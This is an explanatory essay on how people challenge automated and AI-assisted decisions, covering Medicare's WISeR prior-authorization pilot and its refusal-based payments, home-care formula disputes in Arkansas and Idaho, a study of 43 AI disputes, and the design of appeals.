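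CMS had reasons to act. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports that spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years and that the inspector general had warned of fraud. The official in charge of WISeR told reporters that it is meant to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicted only a modest effect in the first year, partly because relatively few people use the 13 services.

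The payment rules have attracted the most criticism. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a payment when it refuses a request that doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules. To calculate the payment, CMS starts from the average amount Medicare spends on the service in that region, then applies a discount, the company's share, and an adjustment for how accurate and punctual the company's decisions are. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered campaigns against the programme. Its article *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts the share at up to 25% of the savings and reports that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

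Suppose Medicare normally spends $1,000 on an injection. Leaving the discount aside, a company with a 25% share would earn $250 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. A low score for accuracy and punctuality cuts the payment by only 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit (EFF, 2026). The company would still get at least $225.

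CMS has built in several safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. CMS audits the companies and can end a contract for poor performance. Each company gets at most one payment per patient for a given service and pays to handle every repeated request, so careless refusals can be expensive. The company also loses the payment if the clinic later succeeds with a new request or an appeal.

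The last safeguard works only if somebody keeps pursuing the case. If appeals against WISeR refusals changed as few decisions as those in traditional Medicare did in 2022, a company would lose its payment on appeal for 18 of every 1,000 refusals. Repeated requests should overturn more, and they matter more here than formal appeals because a clinic generally has to treat the patient and risk not getting paid before it can appeal formally. According to the Senate record, as copied by congress.wiki (2026), when a company refuses a request in advance, Medicare denies the later claim for payment, and the clinic can appeal against that denial. The clinic may also lose the payment for associated items, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

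A clinic that can't take this risk can instead resubmit the request as often as it likes and ask for a discussion between clinicians each time. This is a useful form of case-level challenge and cheaper than a hearing, but in practice only the clinic can use it. A patient whose doctor gives up after the second attempt has little to appeal, because she hasn't been treated and there is no claim.

### WISeR's first months

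In June 2026, House members wrote to CMS asking for the programme's approval, refusal and appeal rates (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). They complained that the agency had "not yet released comprehensive data", according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, and asked when it would share the findings of its first audit.

The lawsuit has filled part of the gap. Records released in September show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington state, refused more requests than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a plan to correct its performance. The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes further letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies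 about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of refusals. CMS was evidently monitoring its contractors, but the public learned this only because a campaign group sued.

Approval rates have differed widely between states. In Texas, the company approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a doctor had reviewed those that failed, according to Washington Post figures in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Of every 1,000 requests, about 380 failed at first and doctors then approved about 220 of those, so the doctors were doing more than confirming the first result. The figures don't show whether software or staff produced that first result, or how many clinics had sent extra documents in the meantime.

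In Ohio the contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was, so later figures are more informative. Innovaccer told the Ohio State Medical Association (2026) that it had logged 45,000 cases since May. It dismissed about 22%, for example because the service wasn't covered by the programme, and approved about 80%, presumably of the cases it decided. Neither state's figures include an independent check of whether the refusals were correct.

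The programme has probably also reduced the number of people who ask for treatment. Researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country before the launch and in the six months after it. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the decline must come from refusals, but some may come from clinics that stopped offering a treatment or patients who stopped seeking it. Appeal figures will never include patients who went without treatment for either of those last two reasons.

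Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, shows how this can happen. He used to drive two and a half hours each way for a regular spinal injection. Under WISeR he had to make the trip twice, which meant ten hours of driving. When the clinic asked him to come again to fill in a form about how he felt, he didn't go. Nobody had refused him anything, so he had no decision to challenge.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

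A patient under WISeR can at least look up Medicare's coverage rules. In two American states, a formula cut some of the home care people already had, and they had much more trouble challenging the cuts. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) includes both states' disputes among its 43 cases.

Arkansas used a system called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled and elderly people on Medicaid. RUGS sorts people into groups by fixed rules and involves no modern AI. Nearly half of recipients had their hours cut substantially. A person who learns only her new number of hours can't tell whether an assessor recorded something wrongly or the rules give too few hours to people with her illness.

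State officials defended the system as "much more objective" than human assessors and pointed out that some people's hours had gone up. When recipients sued, the state argued that they first had to go through its own appeals procedure, but the Supreme Court rejected this. The state then gave individual plaintiffs exceptions and back payments but resisted having the formula audited or withdrawn. It abandoned the system only after further lawsuits and a public outcry. Recipients therefore won challenges to their individual cases well before they won the challenge to the formula, and people who hadn't sued had to wait for that later win.

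Idaho's dispute was about the formula that set Medicaid budgets for people with disabilities. The state called the formula a trade secret, which made the calculation very hard to challenge. The plaintiffs argued instead that the state had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. That argument didn't depend on finding a mathematical mistake, and in 2017 it led to a settlement that required the state to replace the formula. By 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began, Idaho still hadn't fully replaced it.

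Pi and colleagues advise people to frame a challenge around procedural rights, not solely as a technical dispute, so that the organisation's technical claims don't determine what is debated. This is good advice, especially where the organisation controls all the technical evidence. But a court that rules only on procedure may order a better explanation and a fair hearing without deciding whether the hours of care were right, so a recipient could win and still get too few.

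### How organisations push back

The 43 disputes cover far more than health care. The researchers gathered them from a public database of AI incidents, earlier studies and press reports, and kept only those in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation. Three of the researchers then coded who had complained, about what, and how the organisation had replied.

Individuals mostly challenged something that had happened to them, such as misleading advice from an airline's chatbot. Campaign groups brought cases on behalf of larger populations, often through class actions or complaints to regulators. Unions and employees sometimes objected before any harm had occurred because they thought a use was wrong in itself, as Google staff did over a contract with the Israeli government. Even regulators sometimes lacked the power to enforce their demands. European authorities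 fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI several times, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no assets in Europe.

Many disputes began with one bad result and spread to the design of the system or how an organisation had bought and supervised it. The organisations usually resisted, and the study sorts their responses into six kinds.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, said that employers made the hiring decisions |
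| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials pointed to people whose care hours had increased |
| Restricting who can complain, or where | Clearview AI argued that a privacy law in Illinois didn't apply to a company in New York |
| Defending the system | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called an exam-grading formula "robust" |
| Withholding information | Idaho claimed that its budget formula was a trade secret |
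| Conceding a little, or delaying | Amazon continued a disputed practice while it appealed against a fine |

The first and fourth responses are easier to give when a system only advises. Workday could say its clients decided. UnitedHealth, which faces a class action over software that allegedly led it to refuse care, said its tool only advised the people who decide. In Detroit, a false facial recognition match led police to accuse a woman who was eight months pregnant. The police chief blamed "poor investigative work" by his officers and defended the technology.

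The study acknowledges that any of these statements may be true in a particular case, but together they can leave the affected person, like the woman at the clinic, with nobody to challenge. The court rejected Workday's argument, though the case remains unresolved. The study recommends finding out early which companies and agencies designed, bought and used a system, and addressing the complaint to several of them at once. Few people who are refused a treatment could do this alone, so the agency has reason to name its supplier in the refusal letter.

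Four disputes ended within the year they began. The UK withdrew its exam-grading formula, Stanford University stopped using one to allocate COVID-19 vaccines, and two organisations shut down chatbots. In each case the harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible, and the organisation had a cheap alternative, such as teachers' grades in the UK. But in São Paulo, the authorities argued that giving up facial recognition on the metro would cost more than keeping it, because they had already invested in it. An agency that wants people to be able to challenge its system should therefore keep the previous procedure usable for a while after the launch. If it dismisses the staff who did the work by hand, it may not be able to afford to act on even a justified complaint.

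The study can't show how often such challenges succeed. It relies on public sources, and the search terms for the incident database included "lawsuit", "protest" and "strike", so it largely misses quiet complaints that an agency settled or ignored. The insurance figures count every appeal but contain almost nothing about what people said or how the insurer replied.

### Disputes with no decision to appeal

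People who object to an environmental risk often have to campaign because they haven't been sent a decision to appeal. One of the 43 disputes concerned a proposed data centre in Peculiar, a small town in Missouri. The developer required confidentiality agreements that prevented elected representatives from sharing details of the project with residents. Residents who wanted to object to the noise or land use had to do so without knowing what the company planned.

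Local activists have blocked data centres in Missouri and Indiana, so people without a right of appeal can still win. But campaigning takes time, money and organisation, and some neighbourhoods have much more of these than others. Filling in an appeal form is easier, though the insurance figures suggest that nearly nine in ten people may still not do it.

When harm hasn't yet happened, Pi and colleagues suggest gathering evidence first, for example through coordinated requests for government records. The lawsuit over WISeR shows what this can achieve. It revealed the payment rules and the long delays, which patients, doctors and members of Congress can now cite, although it didn't reverse any individual refusal. But a specialist organisation needed about half a year to get the first large batch of records, so residents who expect a vote next month can't depend on this route alone.

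### Being heard and getting an error corrected

An appeals procedure can persuade people that a decision was fair without correcting many mistakes. Abiri draws on Tyler's research to argue that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they get reasons they can understand. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions. He thinks such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary, but that good procedure doesn't justify a company having the power to make them.

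Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 treatments and 200 of the refusals are wrong. Under one procedure, a friendly, well-informed person phones everyone who appeals. If 115 people appeal and 30 of them get their treatment, 100 of the 115 might say afterwards that the insurer treated them fairly. Under a second procedure, the insurer speaks to nobody, but an independent clinician rereads all 1,000 files and corrects 150 mistakes. The first procedure would score higher in a satisfaction survey, although it leaves 170 people wrongly without treatment, compared with 50 under the second.

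The Texas figures suggest that the second procedure is realistic, because doctors there approved more than half of the requests that had failed at first. But a reviewer who sees only the file will repeat any mistake in it. The 80-year-old whose record didn't mention that she lived alone would be refused again. The insurer needs to hear from her to correct the record, as well as out of respect for her. After every refusal, it could show the patient the facts in the file, ask what is missing, and then automatically send the case to a second clinician.

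Abiri also wants published deadlines, reviewers who have access to the relevant information, and remedies that can change the rule as well as the result. An insurer that met these conditions would still have to measure the two benefits separately. It could ask people who appealed, including those who lost, whether anyone had answered their argument. It could find remaining errors by rereading a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

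In Ohio, Innovaccer receives 80 to 100 calls, voicemails and emails every weekday, and 70% of them only ask what is happening with a request. A web page that showed each request's progress would answer most of these people, and they would probably feel better treated, but it wouldn't correct any wrong refusals.
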